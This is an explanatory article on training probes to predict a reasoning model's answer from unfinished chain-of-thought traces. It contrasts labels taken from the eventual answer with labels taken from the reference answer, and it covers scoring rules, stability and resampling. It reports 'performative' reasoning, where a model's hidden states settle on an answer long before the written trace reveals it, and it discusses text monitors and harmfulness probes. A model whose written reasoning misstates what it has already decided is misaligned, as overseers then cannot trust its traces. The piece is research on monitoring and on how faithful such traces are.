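# Predicting answers from partial reasoning traces: heads trained on the model's eventual answer and heads trained on the correct answer

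## Two questions to ask of an unfinished reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words, and the model often keeps checking long after its answer has stopped changing. Researchers have trained small predictors to predict an answer from an unfinished trace. Each training example can be labeled with either the answer the model eventually gave or the correct answer. These labels differ when the model gets the question wrong, so a predictor trained on one can be badly wrong about the other.

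In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about what Python 3 outputs for the line `print tuple[0]` when the tuple's first entry is 'abcd'. Early in the trace, a predictor that reads the model's internal state favours option B, which fits the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90%. At step 38 the model turns to Python 3, where `print` works differently, and both the text and the predictor switch to another option. Goodfire's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, identifies that option as C.

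If that trace is cut at step 30, we can ask what the model will eventually answer and what the correct answer is. The model will answer C. Finding the correct answer requires an answer key, because the rest of the trace only shows what the model answers.

### The terms

A *prefix* is the question plus the trace up to some step. Papers define a step differently. Boppana and colleagues cut at paragraph breaks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cuts after every sentence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) merges paragraphs until each step has at least 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes at one token. A *head* is a small trained predictor that takes in a prefix, as text or as hidden states,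 and outputs probabilities. A *probe* is a head that takes in hidden states. The *training label* is the output the head learns to produce for a prefix.

Every prefix has three answers. The *eventual answer* is the one the model gives when it finishes the trace. The *current answer* is the one it would give if it were stopped at the prefix and made to answer. The *reference answer* is the one the dataset lists as correct.

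Getting the model's current answer requires an intervention called *forced answering*. Boppana and colleagues cut the trace, insert the marker that closes the model's reasoning and the opening of an answer field, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the four option letters as its next token. The answer the model gives when interrupted may not be one it has worked out. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports a trace of 3,683 tokens in which the model returned 0 at 27 forced answers in a row, from token 64 to token 1,728, and describes that 0 as a mere placeholder. On another question, which had no answer options, the model returned the letter D for more than two thirds of the trace and gave the correct value, 1/8, only at the last check.

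The reference answer can also be faulty. Boppana and colleagues dropped 420 of the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, based on its error annotations. Any mistakes left in an answer key carry over to the labels built from it.

Both ways of labelling are older than today's reasoning models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a head to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, with labels from 30 sampled answers per question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer and counted how often it matched the answer from the full trace. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

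### Five labels for one prefix

Suppose the model answers B when forced to answer at step 30 of the Python trace, but its eventual answer is C. The table gives five labels for this prefix under two answer keys, one listing C and the other B.

| Label | What it takes to compute | Value if the key lists C | Value if the key lists B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the eventual answer | The finished trace | C | C |
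| Stability label (current answer equals eventual answer) | A forced answer and the finished trace | 0 | 0 |
| Identity of the reference answer | The key | C | B |
| Correctness of the current answer | A forced answer and the key | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness of the eventual answer | The finished trace and the key | 1 | 0 |

An *eventual-answer head* is trained on the eventual answer's identity or on stability, and a *ground-truth head* is trained on any label that depends on the answer key. Swapping the key changes every ground-truth label in the table, even though the trace stays the same.

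Identity and stability are easy to confuse because both depend only on the model. But a head could correctly predict at step 30 that the model will eventually answer C, while the model itself would still answer B at that step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that an answer a probe can decode early may not be one the model currently prefers, or one that will survive further computation.

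Correctness of the eventual answer is the hardest of the five to interpret. It depends on both what the model is disposed to answer and what is true, so a head can predict it well with little information about this particular model. Kadavath and colleagues worried that their own head might have learned how hard a question is in general. To test this, they took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's head gave an average probability of 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's head averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. These gaps of about six percentage points show that each head had learned something about its own model, but the rest of what the heads had learned may well have been about the questions.

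Stability limits which combinations of the two correctness labels are possible. If the current answer equals the eventual answer, both are right or both are wrong. If they differ, at most one is right, assuming the question has a single correct answer. That leaves five possible cases, all of which occur.

- **Right, and stays right.** *Settle* (2026) reports that 87.8% of the traces of one small model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, contain an early correct answer that persists at every later check. The median trace first reaches it about a fifth of the way in.
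- **Wrong, and stays wrong.** *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, found that in 33.8% of one model's errors the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the trace.
- **Wrong, then right.** The Python trace is an example, if the key lists C.
- **Right, then wrong.** A LessWrong post, *fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance*, calls the starting point of such a trace "fragile correctness". *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an audit of ten stopping methods, found more of these reversals than randomness in the model's output would produce.
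- **Wrong, then wrong in another way.** In one trace from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* the model repeated 52 often enough to trigger a stopping rule at token 384. Left to run, it ended on 154, which was also wrong.

Accuracy at a single point in the trace doesn't show whether a model with a wrong answer is still changing its answer or has settled on it. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both how accuracy grows along each trace and how quickly the model's probability concentrates on an answer.

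### Who needs which label

Testing whether a written trace reflects what the model has settled on requires a label that comes from the model alone. Boppana and colleagues compare a probe and forced answering with a *monitor*, a second language model that reads only the text so far and predicts the first model's answer. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer matches the eventual answer well before the monitor does. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", their probe put over 90% on option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. This would be just as interesting if B were wrong. A ground-truth head would make the result ambiguous, since a low score could mean that the model was undecided or that it had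 decided on a wrong answer.

Scalena and colleagues use a stability label to find the step at which the answer settles, whether or not it is correct. But their selection of traces depends on the reference answer. They keep only traces in which the reasoning raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so nearly all of these should end correctly. On a trace that ends correctly, "same as the eventual answer" and "correct" are the same label. Anyone judging a paper of this kind should check how it selected its traces as well as how it computed its labels.

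A system could decide when to stop generating by predicting either whether the current answer is stable or whether it is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, train on correctness and stop once the probe's confidence is high enough, which saved 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, built both kinds of head and argue for stability. Training a stability head requires no answer key, which is hard to get for questions from real users. A stability head can also be used to end the trace once the answer stops changing, even on questions the model will never get right, where a system waiting for a correct answer has no good place to stop.

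Predicting stability lets a system reproduce the model's eventual answers, including the wrong ones, with less computation. If the current answer is right but the model is about to abandon it, the stability label is 0, and a system that follows the label keeps generating and loses the right answer. Few people who deploy a model want its errors reproduced for their own sake. Boppana and colleagues train on the model's eventual answer but score early stopping against the correct answer.

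Someone looking for errors needs the correct answers. The obvious label is whether the eventual answer is correct, but Subhnil and colleagues point out that this gives the same 0 to a problem beyond the model's ability, a problem that another attempt would have solved, and a sound trace that a single bad step ruined. To tell these cases apart, they estimate the *continuation value* of each prefix, which is the probability that a fresh continuation from it ends in a correct answer, by sampling between 4 and 16 continuations and counting the correct ones. A single trace supplies only one such outcome, so its eventual correctness is a noisy estimate of the continuation value.

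Predicting the identity of the reference answer is also useful for finding out whether hidden states contain the right answer even when the model fails to give it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, where a predictor judges whether a given number appears in the reference solution. Their models reason in six steps of hidden states, with no written trace. The paper separates this task from three others: predicting the identity of the eventual answer, whether that answer is correct, and whether the answer would be correct if the model stopped now. The test for the eventual answer's identity offers four candidates and draws on the reference answer for its wrong options, so a predictor that had only learned to pick the correct answer would fail on questions the model gets wrong.

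### What papers call these labels

Authors rarely use the names above, and "correct" alone can refer to the current or the eventual answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "accuracy probe" in a setting where the model answers directly, without a trace, so there is only one answer to judge. It compares this probe with one trained on how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, a label that doesn't require an answer key. *BLADE* (2026) forces several completions from the same prefix and keeps a label only when they all agree on the outcome.

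| Source | Its term | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | "Supervised" | Head trained on the correctness of the current answer |
| Wu and colleagues | "Consistent" | Head trained on the stability label |
| Scalena and colleagues | "Final-guess", "mid-guess" | Stability label 1 or 0, where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold ("no-guess" where it does not) |
| Lanham and colleagues | "Early answering" | Forced answering, scored by the stability label |
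| Subhnil and colleagues | "Final label", "confidence probe" | Correctness of the eventual answer, and the probe trained on it |
| Kossen and colleagues | "Accuracy probe" | Probe trained on the correctness of the eventual answer, without a trace |
| Kadavath and colleagues | "P(IK)", for "I know" | Probability that the eventual answer is correct, given the question alone |
| *BLADE* | "Prefix sufficiency" | Correctness of the current answer, unanimous over several forced completions |
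| *Settle* | "Stable correctness" | Correctness of the current answer and of every later one |

Zhang and colleagues' method fits the scheme less neatly. They use a second language model to find the provisional answers the reasoning model has already written in its trace, rather than forcing answers, and to check each one against the key. This gives the correctness of the current answer at those points. For the paragraphs in between, they use the correctness of the next answer the model writes, which it may still revise several times before it finishes.

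## What each label makes the head estimate

To train a head, researchers run it on many prefixes, compare each output with the label, and adjust the head to reduce a penalty. With a suitable penalty, the outputs approach a probability that depends on the choice of label.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, for example, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens 71% of the time and a head always outputs p, the average penalty is

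0.71(1 − p)² + 0.29p² = 0.2059 + (p − 0.71)²

The last term is zero at p = 0.71, so the best output is the true frequency. With the absolute error |p − y|, the average is 0.71 − 0.42p, which keeps falling as p rises. The head would therefore learn to output 1, meaning certainty, for an event that fails to happen 29% of the time.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, develop the general theory with scores as rewards to maximise, and use weather forecasts to show the problems an appealing but improper rule can cause. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties to minimise, which is closer to how people train heads.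 The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Most classifiers train on it, under the name cross-entropy.

A head makes a separate forecast for every prefix, and a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review covers this case. Under a strictly proper rule, the average penalty is smallest when the forecast for each input equals the distribution of the outcome given that input. Write h for what the head reads from a prefix, A for the eventual answer and R for the reference answer. An ideal head has unlimited training data and can give every h its own output. For each possible answer a, it outputs

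- P(A = a | h) if it trains on the eventual answer
- P(R = a | h) if it trains on the reference answer.

A head trained on the model's eventual answer and a head trained on the correct answer can have the same architecture, inputs and penalty. The probe of Boppana and colleagues estimates P(A = a | h).

### One hundred traces that look alike

In a hypothetical example, 100 prefixes from different four-option questions all give a head the same input, h. The model answers B if it is forced to answer at any of these prefixes. If it is allowed to finish reasoning, it ends 95 of the traces with B and 5 with C. The table also sorts the traces by the answer in the answer key.

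| | Key lists B | Key lists C | Key lists D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ends in B | 70 | 15 | 10 | 95 |
| Trace ends in C | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 71 | 19 | 10 | 100 |

The row totals give the ideal output of the eventual-answer head, 0.95 for B and 0.05 for C. The column totals give the ideal output of the ground-truth head, 0.71 for B, 0.19 for C and 0.10 for D. An ideal head trained on the stability label would output 0.95, since the current answer is B in every trace. One trained on the correctness of the current answer would output 0.71. One trained on the correctness of the eventual answer would output 0.74, because the model ends on the listed answer in 74 traces, 70 with B and 4 with C.

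The model never ends on D, so the ideal eventual-answer head gives D a probability of zero, yet D is correct in ten of the traces. If this head were scored against the answer key with the logarithmic score, its penalty would be infinite on each of those ten traces. A real head would give D some small probability, so its penalty would be large but finite.

Even together, the two identity heads don't determine how often the model's final answer is correct. The table's row and column totals are consistent with as few as 66 correct answers or as many as 76. Treating the two outputs as independent gives 0.95 × 0.71 + 0.05 × 0.19, or about 0.68, which is too low because the model mostly switches to C on questions where C is right.

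The 0.71 for the reference answer is a frequency over all the questions whose prefixes the head can't tell apart, since the correct answer to any one question isn't random. Every prefix contains its question, so a sufficiently able head could distinguish the questions and give the right option for each with certainty. It would then be solving the questions itself, and we would learn nothing from its output about the model that wrote the trace. An eventual-answer head usually can't reach certainty, even when it uses the full prefix, because the model draws its next tokens at random and may still end on different answers.

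### From stability to correctness

Training a stability head takes no answer key, so it would be convenient to turn its output into a probability of being correct. The conversion is

P(current correct) = P(stable) × P(current correct | stable) + P(switch) × P(current correct | switch)

In the example, the current answer B is right in 70 of the 95 stable traces and in 1 of the 5 that switch:

P(current correct) = 0.95 × 70/95 + 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71

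This agrees with the table. The stability head supplies the 0.95 and the 0.05, but the other two fractions have to come from an answer key, and the result depends heavily on how often the model is right in stable traces. The current answer would be correct with probability 0.96 if the model were right in every stable trace, and 0.01 if it were wrong in every one. The stability head would output 0.95 in both cases.

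For the eventual answer, the last fraction becomes 4/5 and the total becomes 0.74. The two correctness probabilities differ by at most the probability of a switch, because a stable trace has the same current and eventual answer. The choice between the two correctness labels therefore matters little late in a trace, when switches are rare. Even then, the probability that the answer is stable can be far from the probability that it is correct.

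Reading the 0.95 as the probability that B is correct overstates that probability by 0.24. The average Brier penalty rises by the square of this error, about 0.058, from 0.206 to 0.264. The average logarithmic penalty rises from 0.60 to 0.91. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the outcome itself. All 100 traces get the same output here, so discrimination within the group is zero. The Brier score of 0.264 is therefore 0.206 uncertainty plus 0.058 miscalibration with respect to correctness. The same output is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of stability, since exactly 95% of the traces keep their answer.

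An ordinary test set may not expose the mistake, because the eventual answer and the reference answer differ only on traces that end wrong. The example has 26 of these, enough for the two heads to give clearly different estimates. But if the model is right on 95% of a test set, a head that always predicts the model's eventual answer also scores 95% against the key, and a head that always predicts the correct answer matches the model's choice 95% of the time. So if a paper reports that its probe predicts "the answer" with 94% accuracy, readers can't tell from that number which label it used.

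The number of informative traces can also be small. Boppana and colleagues evaluated their probes on 528 held-out MMLU-Redux questions. If a model answered 95% of them correctly, the two labels would disagree on about 26 traces. Comparing stability with the correctness of the current answer has the same weakness.

### Copying one outcome to every step

A finished trace has one eventual answer but many prefixes. An easy way to label the prefixes is to give each one the correctness of the eventual answer. This seems crude, because a sound first step gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake at the end, and a confused one gets a 1 if the model recovers. Subhnil and colleagues work out what a head learns from such labels in their Proposition 1.

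Let Y be 1 if the eventual answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let s be a full prefix, h the hidden states that the head reads from it, and V(s) its continuation value. If the training copies Y to every step and uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the ideal head is

g*(h) = E[Y | h] = E[V(s) | h]

where E[ · | h] is the average over all training prefixes that produce the same h. In words, the ideal output is the average continuation value of the prefixes that look alike to the head.

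The proof has two steps. First, among prefixes with the same h, Y equals 1 with some frequency, and a strictly proper rule makes that frequency the best output. Second, for each set of identical prefixes within this group, the expected frequency of correct endings is V(s) by definition, so the frequency for the whole group is the average of the V(s). The unfair 0 on the sound first step does no lasting harm because it is averaged with the 1s from other traces that begin the same way and end correctly.

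The average counts each trace once per step, so long traces can weigh more. This affects a head that can't tell early steps from late ones. If a wrong trace of 40 steps and a correct trace of 10 steps look alike throughout, the ideal output is 10/50, or 0.2, although half of the traces end correctly. The weighting has no effect if the head's input reveals the step number, because each trace supplies only one prefix at a given step.

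Yu, Gao and Wang proved an earlier version of this result for squared error in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). They showed that the best output for a partial solution is the fraction of sampled solutions beginning with it that reach the correct answer. They concluded that a head trained on copied outcomes predicts whether a partial solution will reach the correct answer, whereas one trained on step-by-step labels grades the steps already written. They used the first kind of head to choose which partial solutions to extend.

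Two traces of several thousand words rarely share more than their opening, so for most prefixes the fraction in the formula has a denominator of one and equals 0 or 1. A head can approach the continuation value only by pooling prefixes that are similar but not identical, and the result depends on which prefixes it treats as similar.

For this reason, the ideal output equals the true V(s) of each prefix only if the hidden states keep everything in the prefix that bears on whether a continuation will end correctly. Subhnil and colleagues call this condition *representation sufficiency*. Without it, the head averages over prefixes with different values. In the 100-trace example, where the eventual answer is correct with probability 0.74, half of the prefixes might have a continuation value of 0.94 and the other half 0.54. If the hidden states did not distinguish the two halves, the ideal head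 would output 0.74 for all of them, an error of 0.20 on each prefix. An ordinary calibration check would miss this error because 74% of the traces do end correctly.

Subhnil and colleagues did not test the condition. They acknowledge that their probes, which read two layers at one token per step, may discard relevant information.

Proposition 1 is about the eventual answer, so it is a poor guide to whether the model can safely stop now. At the start of an easy problem, nearly every continuation may end correctly, so the continuation value is close to 1. An answer forced at that point could still be wrong, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. A system that stops when the head's output is high would then stop too early.

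### One ending is one draw

Because a model usually samples its tokens at random, the same prefix can lead to different answers. The 95-to-5 split in the example could arise because each of the 100 prefixes has a 5% chance of ending in C, or because 95 of them always end in B and the other 5 always end in C, with nothing in h to distinguish them. If each prefix has only one recorded ending, the two cases produce the same table and the same ideal output. In the second case, a head with richer input could pick out the five traces that will switch, but in the first case no head could, because the switch depends on tokens that haven't been sampled yet.

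Sampling several continuations from each prefix distinguishes these cases. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, did this for 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. At every token of one model's traces and every sentence of the other's, they sampled 200 continuations for each plausible next token and recorded the final answers. This took 1.77 billion tokens.

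The random error in the counts shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of continuations. For an answer with a true probability of 0.95, simple sampling gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 20 continuations and 1.5 points with 200. With few continuations, the distribution of answers seems to jump throughout the trace. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 1,000 continuations on two questions, and most of the jumps disappeared. The distribution then stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, except at a few *forking points* where it changed sharply, sometimes at a single token.

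They used this pattern to reduce the number of continuations they had to sample. Between forking points, neighbouring positions have nearly the same distribution, so their counts can be pooled. When they sampled every fourth token, pooling made 5 continuations per position about as accurate as 25 without it. Pooling helped less with larger samples, and at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. The continuations were limited to 400 and 1,536 tokens, so the pattern may not hold for traces many times longer.

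Pooling works because each position has its own sampled continuations. Copying one trace's outcome to 30 steps also produces 30 training rows, but their labels all come from the same sample.

That draw can be misleading even near the end of a trace. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut traces from two reasoning models at 90% of their length and let the models finish them again. On hard maths problems, short traces that had originally ended correctly did so again only about 74% of the time on average, and some traces that had ended wrong now ended correctly. Part of this is regression to the mean, because the traces were sorted by a noisy result and then measured again. Still, a prefix labelled 1 can have a continuation value well below 1.

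To get better rewards for reinforcement learning, Qian and colleagues replaced each trace's outcome with the average outcome of eight continuations. One model trained this way scored 95.4% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% using single outcomes and 94.6% using two continuations. Their method also replaces some wrong traces with corrected ones, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

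Averaging the labels from several continuations reduces noise without changing a head's ideal output, because the expected value of the label stays the same. If the continuation value is 0.74, a single 0-or-1 label has a standard deviation of 0.44, while the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.16. Repeated continuations also let researchers compare a head's output with the value of an individual prefix, which they can't do with a single ending.

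The continuations must all come from the same distribution, though. In each batch that Subhnil and colleagues ran, one continuation was greedy, meaning the model took the most probable token every time, and the others were random samples. If random continuations from a prefix succeed 10% of the time, a batch of eight has an expected success rate of 21% when the greedy continuation succeeds and 9% when it fails, and neither is the quantity in Proposition 1.

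Sampling more continuations gives a more precise estimate of what the model will answer, but estimating the continuation value also requires the answer key. If the model has settled on B and the key lists C, a thousand continuations only show more precisely how often the model will answer B.

Rerunning a model from the question measures something different from rerunning it from a prefix. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a model ten times on each question and labelled each run with its *rerun consistency*, the share of the other valid runs that gave the same answer. Suppose a model misreads a question early in one trace and then reasons carefully to B. Continuations from any point after the misreading would nearly all end in B, so the current answer would be very stable. But fresh runs might nearly all end in C, in which case the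 run's rerun consistency would be close to zero.

Levy and colleagues draw the same distinction. They say Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts a property of the current run, while their own predictor estimates how future runs will turn out. Their predictor is a fine-tuned copy of the model that reads one complete run. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the measured consistency, compared with 0.32 for a version trained on only the question and the final answer. So a single trace carries information about how other runs would end, and much of that information is in the reasoning.

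## Training a head on the model's eventual answers

Training an eventual-answer head takes finished traces and access to the hidden states of the model that wrote them. The procedure is:

1. Let the model under study answer a large set of questions, and save the full traces.
2. Record the answer at the end of each trace. It becomes the label for every prefix of that trace.
3. Cut the traces at random points.
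4. Collect the hidden states for each prefix. One pass over the full trace supplies them all, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.
5. Train the head on the traces of some questions, and test it on the traces of others.

Boppana and colleagues trained heads this way for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The choices made at each step affect what the head learns.

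### Recording the answer

Multiple-choice questions make this easy. Boppana and colleagues told the models to finish with a single letter from A to D, so the head outputs four probabilities. One drawback is that B means something different in every question. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used yes-or-no questions, shuffled which letter stood for "yes", and converted each letter back to "yes" or "no" before training, so a preference for the letter A would not help their head.

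Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers, so Scalena and colleagues predict whether the model's answer will stay the same instead of which answer it will give. A model might give 1/2 at one point and 0.5 at another, and comparing the strings would wrongly count this as a change, so they use a verifier that checks whether the two answers are equivalent. Confidence is also harder to measure. They use the probability of the forced answer's first token, but different answers can share a first token, as 1/2 and 1/8 might. They discard every trace in which this happens. These collisions occur at an average rate of 9%, and removing them biases the sample towards questions whose candidate answers look different.

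Predicting an open-ended answer piece by piece has worked badly so far. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained linear probes to predict single digits of a sum. Two thirds of the way through the trace, the probes were right about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common digit.

Some traces never reach an answer. The same paper dropped responses that hadn't ended after 2,048 tokens. For the final version of its model, this left all 64 two-digit training problems but only 17 of the 64 six-digit ones. A head trained on the remaining responses therefore gets few examples of long traces, where an early prediction would save the most. By contrast, Boppana and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1 30,000 tokens.

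### Prefixes and layers

A head trained only on complete traces could learn to find the sentence that states the answer, and would then be useless before that sentence appears. Boppana and colleagues train on random prefixes so that the head has to work at any length, and evaluate it at every position of the test traces. If the same number of prefixes is taken from each trace, long traces also get no more weight than short ones.

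They trained one probe per layer. For DeepSeek-R1, the probes on layers 20 to 60 could decode the eventual answer, but those on earlier layers mostly could not. Their headline figures use the layer that scored best on the test questions. This makes the figures slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Choosing the layer on separate validation questions prevents this. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single layer by training probes on several layers and learning how to combine their outputs. The combination did as well as the single-layer probes or slightly better.

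A layer where the probe fails may still contain the answer. On a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes for most layers failed, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training. On DeepSeek-R1 itself, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduced the probe's accuracy from 88% to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

### One token or many

The simplest head is a linear probe on the hidden state of the prefix's last token. On MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions in the trace, Boppana and colleagues' linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for their *attention probe*, which reads every token in the prefix. Both used settings chosen in a search over attention probes, so a linear probe with settings tuned for it might do somewhat better.

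An attention probe computes a score for each option a:

score(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ (vₐ · hⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and q and the vₐ are learned vectors. The product q · hⱼ determines how much weight token j gets, and vₐ · hⱼ measures how strongly the token indicates option a. Suppose only one token in a prefix of 1,000 indicates the answer. A plain average gives that token a weight of 0.001. If q · h is 7 for that token and 0 for the rest, the attention probe gives it a weight of e⁷/(e⁷ + 999), or about 0.52.

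*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the single-head version to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and notes that it takes little compute to run while a model generates text. A program can keep running totals of the two sums and update them with each new token.

The linear probe probably fails because the position of the useful tokens varies between traces. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar failure for probes trained on correct answers in Gemma-3 27B. Its single-token probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. Cox and colleagues did well with a single token, but they always used the last one before the reasoning starts.

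Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that probes that pool over tokens predict whether a model's response will be harmful much better than probes that read only the last token. Last-token probes had an average AUC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling, which keeps the largest value seen in each dimension. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 50% is guessing. The last-token score also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, too much to follow how it develops over a trace.

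*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that pooling with learned attention was consistently worse than pooling with a plain average for predicting the labels in two safety datasets. Unbalanced labels were part of the reason, but attention still didn't outperform the average after the labels were balanced. A plain average is worth training as a comparison because it takes almost no extra compute.

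### Splitting by question

Neighbouring prefixes of a trace share nearly all their text and have the same label. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a head can score well by memorising the answer to each question. The LessWrong post therefore keeps all positions from one question in the same fold. Its 500 questions, with 100 positions each, give 50,000 rows but only 500 independent examples, which is fewer than the hidden states' dimensions (about 5,000).

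Several traces of the same question cause the same problem, because the model usually gives the same answer each time. Scalena and colleagues say they split the data by trace, and one of their models produced 3,119 traces from a set of 500 questions. Unless they kept all traces of a question on the same side of the split, their scores on that set may be too high. This doesn't affect their tests on other datasets.

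### Whose traces, and whose labels

Generating traces takes a lot of compute, which training on existing text would avoid. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this approach for predicting harmfulness with seven reasoning models. They trained on examples from a dataset, using its labels, and either inserted the examples into a prompt that asked whether the content was harmful or fed them in as raw messages. They also trained on each model's own traces, with labels based on what the model went on to write. In every case, they tested how well the harmfulness of the model's own response could be predicted. The table shows the average AUC for max pooling.

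| Training text | Source of the label | Five Llama and Qwen models | Two Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples in a template | Dataset | 95.4% | 84.0% |
| Raw dataset messages | Dataset | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| The model's own traces | The model's response | 96.5% | 94.9% |

They conclude that templates do nearly as well as a model's own traces. That holds for the five Llama and Qwen models, but for the Gemma models only with average pooling, where both kinds of training data give 92.8%.

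The option that DeepSeek-R1 will choose is specific to that model, and no dataset lists it, whereas harmfulness means roughly the same thing whoever wrote the text. Using a dataset's reference answers as labels would produce a ground-truth head. Taking labels from another model's traces would train the head to predict that model's errors.

Their mathematics results suggest how much training on templates could hurt a probe's predictions. Template-trained probes predicted whether a model's final answer would be wrong with an AUC of 66–76% on MATH and 31–76% on the easier GSM8K. An AUC of 31% is worse than guessing, although answer formatting explains part of the problem for one model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on how the probe's readings changed, including their trend and how much they fluctuated. With labels from the models' own results on the same dataset,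 it added 20 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH. The model's own traces and answers are the safer training data for an eventual-answer head.

### Results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Boppana and colleagues tested their probes on 528 MMLU-Redux questions and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux. At each step they compared the probe with forced answering and with a monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which could reply "N/A" if the text so far showed no clear preference.

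On MMLU-Redux the probe and the forced answer predicted the eventual answer well from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond all three began near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues quantify this with what they call the performativity rate. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace, take the curve's slope in each 5% of the trace, and average the difference between that slope and the monitor's.

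| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how fast the monitor catches up with the probe, not the size of the gap between them. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1 while the monitor's rises from 0.3 to 1, the average slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the rate is 0.5. If the probe stays 0.3 ahead throughout, the rate is 0, even though the text always lags behind the hidden states. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

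Boppana and colleagues attribute the contrast to difficulty. Results from smaller models fit this account, since the same questions are harder for those models. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 73% for a 32-billion-parameter distilled model and 55% for one with 1.5 billion. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task. In their traces, Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13–23% of the tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. But Scalena and colleagues had excluded every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative traces on those questions.

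Some of the written hesitation corresponds to uncertainty in the hidden states. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's reading stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces contained 0.020 turning points (such as "wait" or "let me reconsider") per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Whether turning points came just before or just after a jump in the probe's reading depended on the model, dataset and window size.

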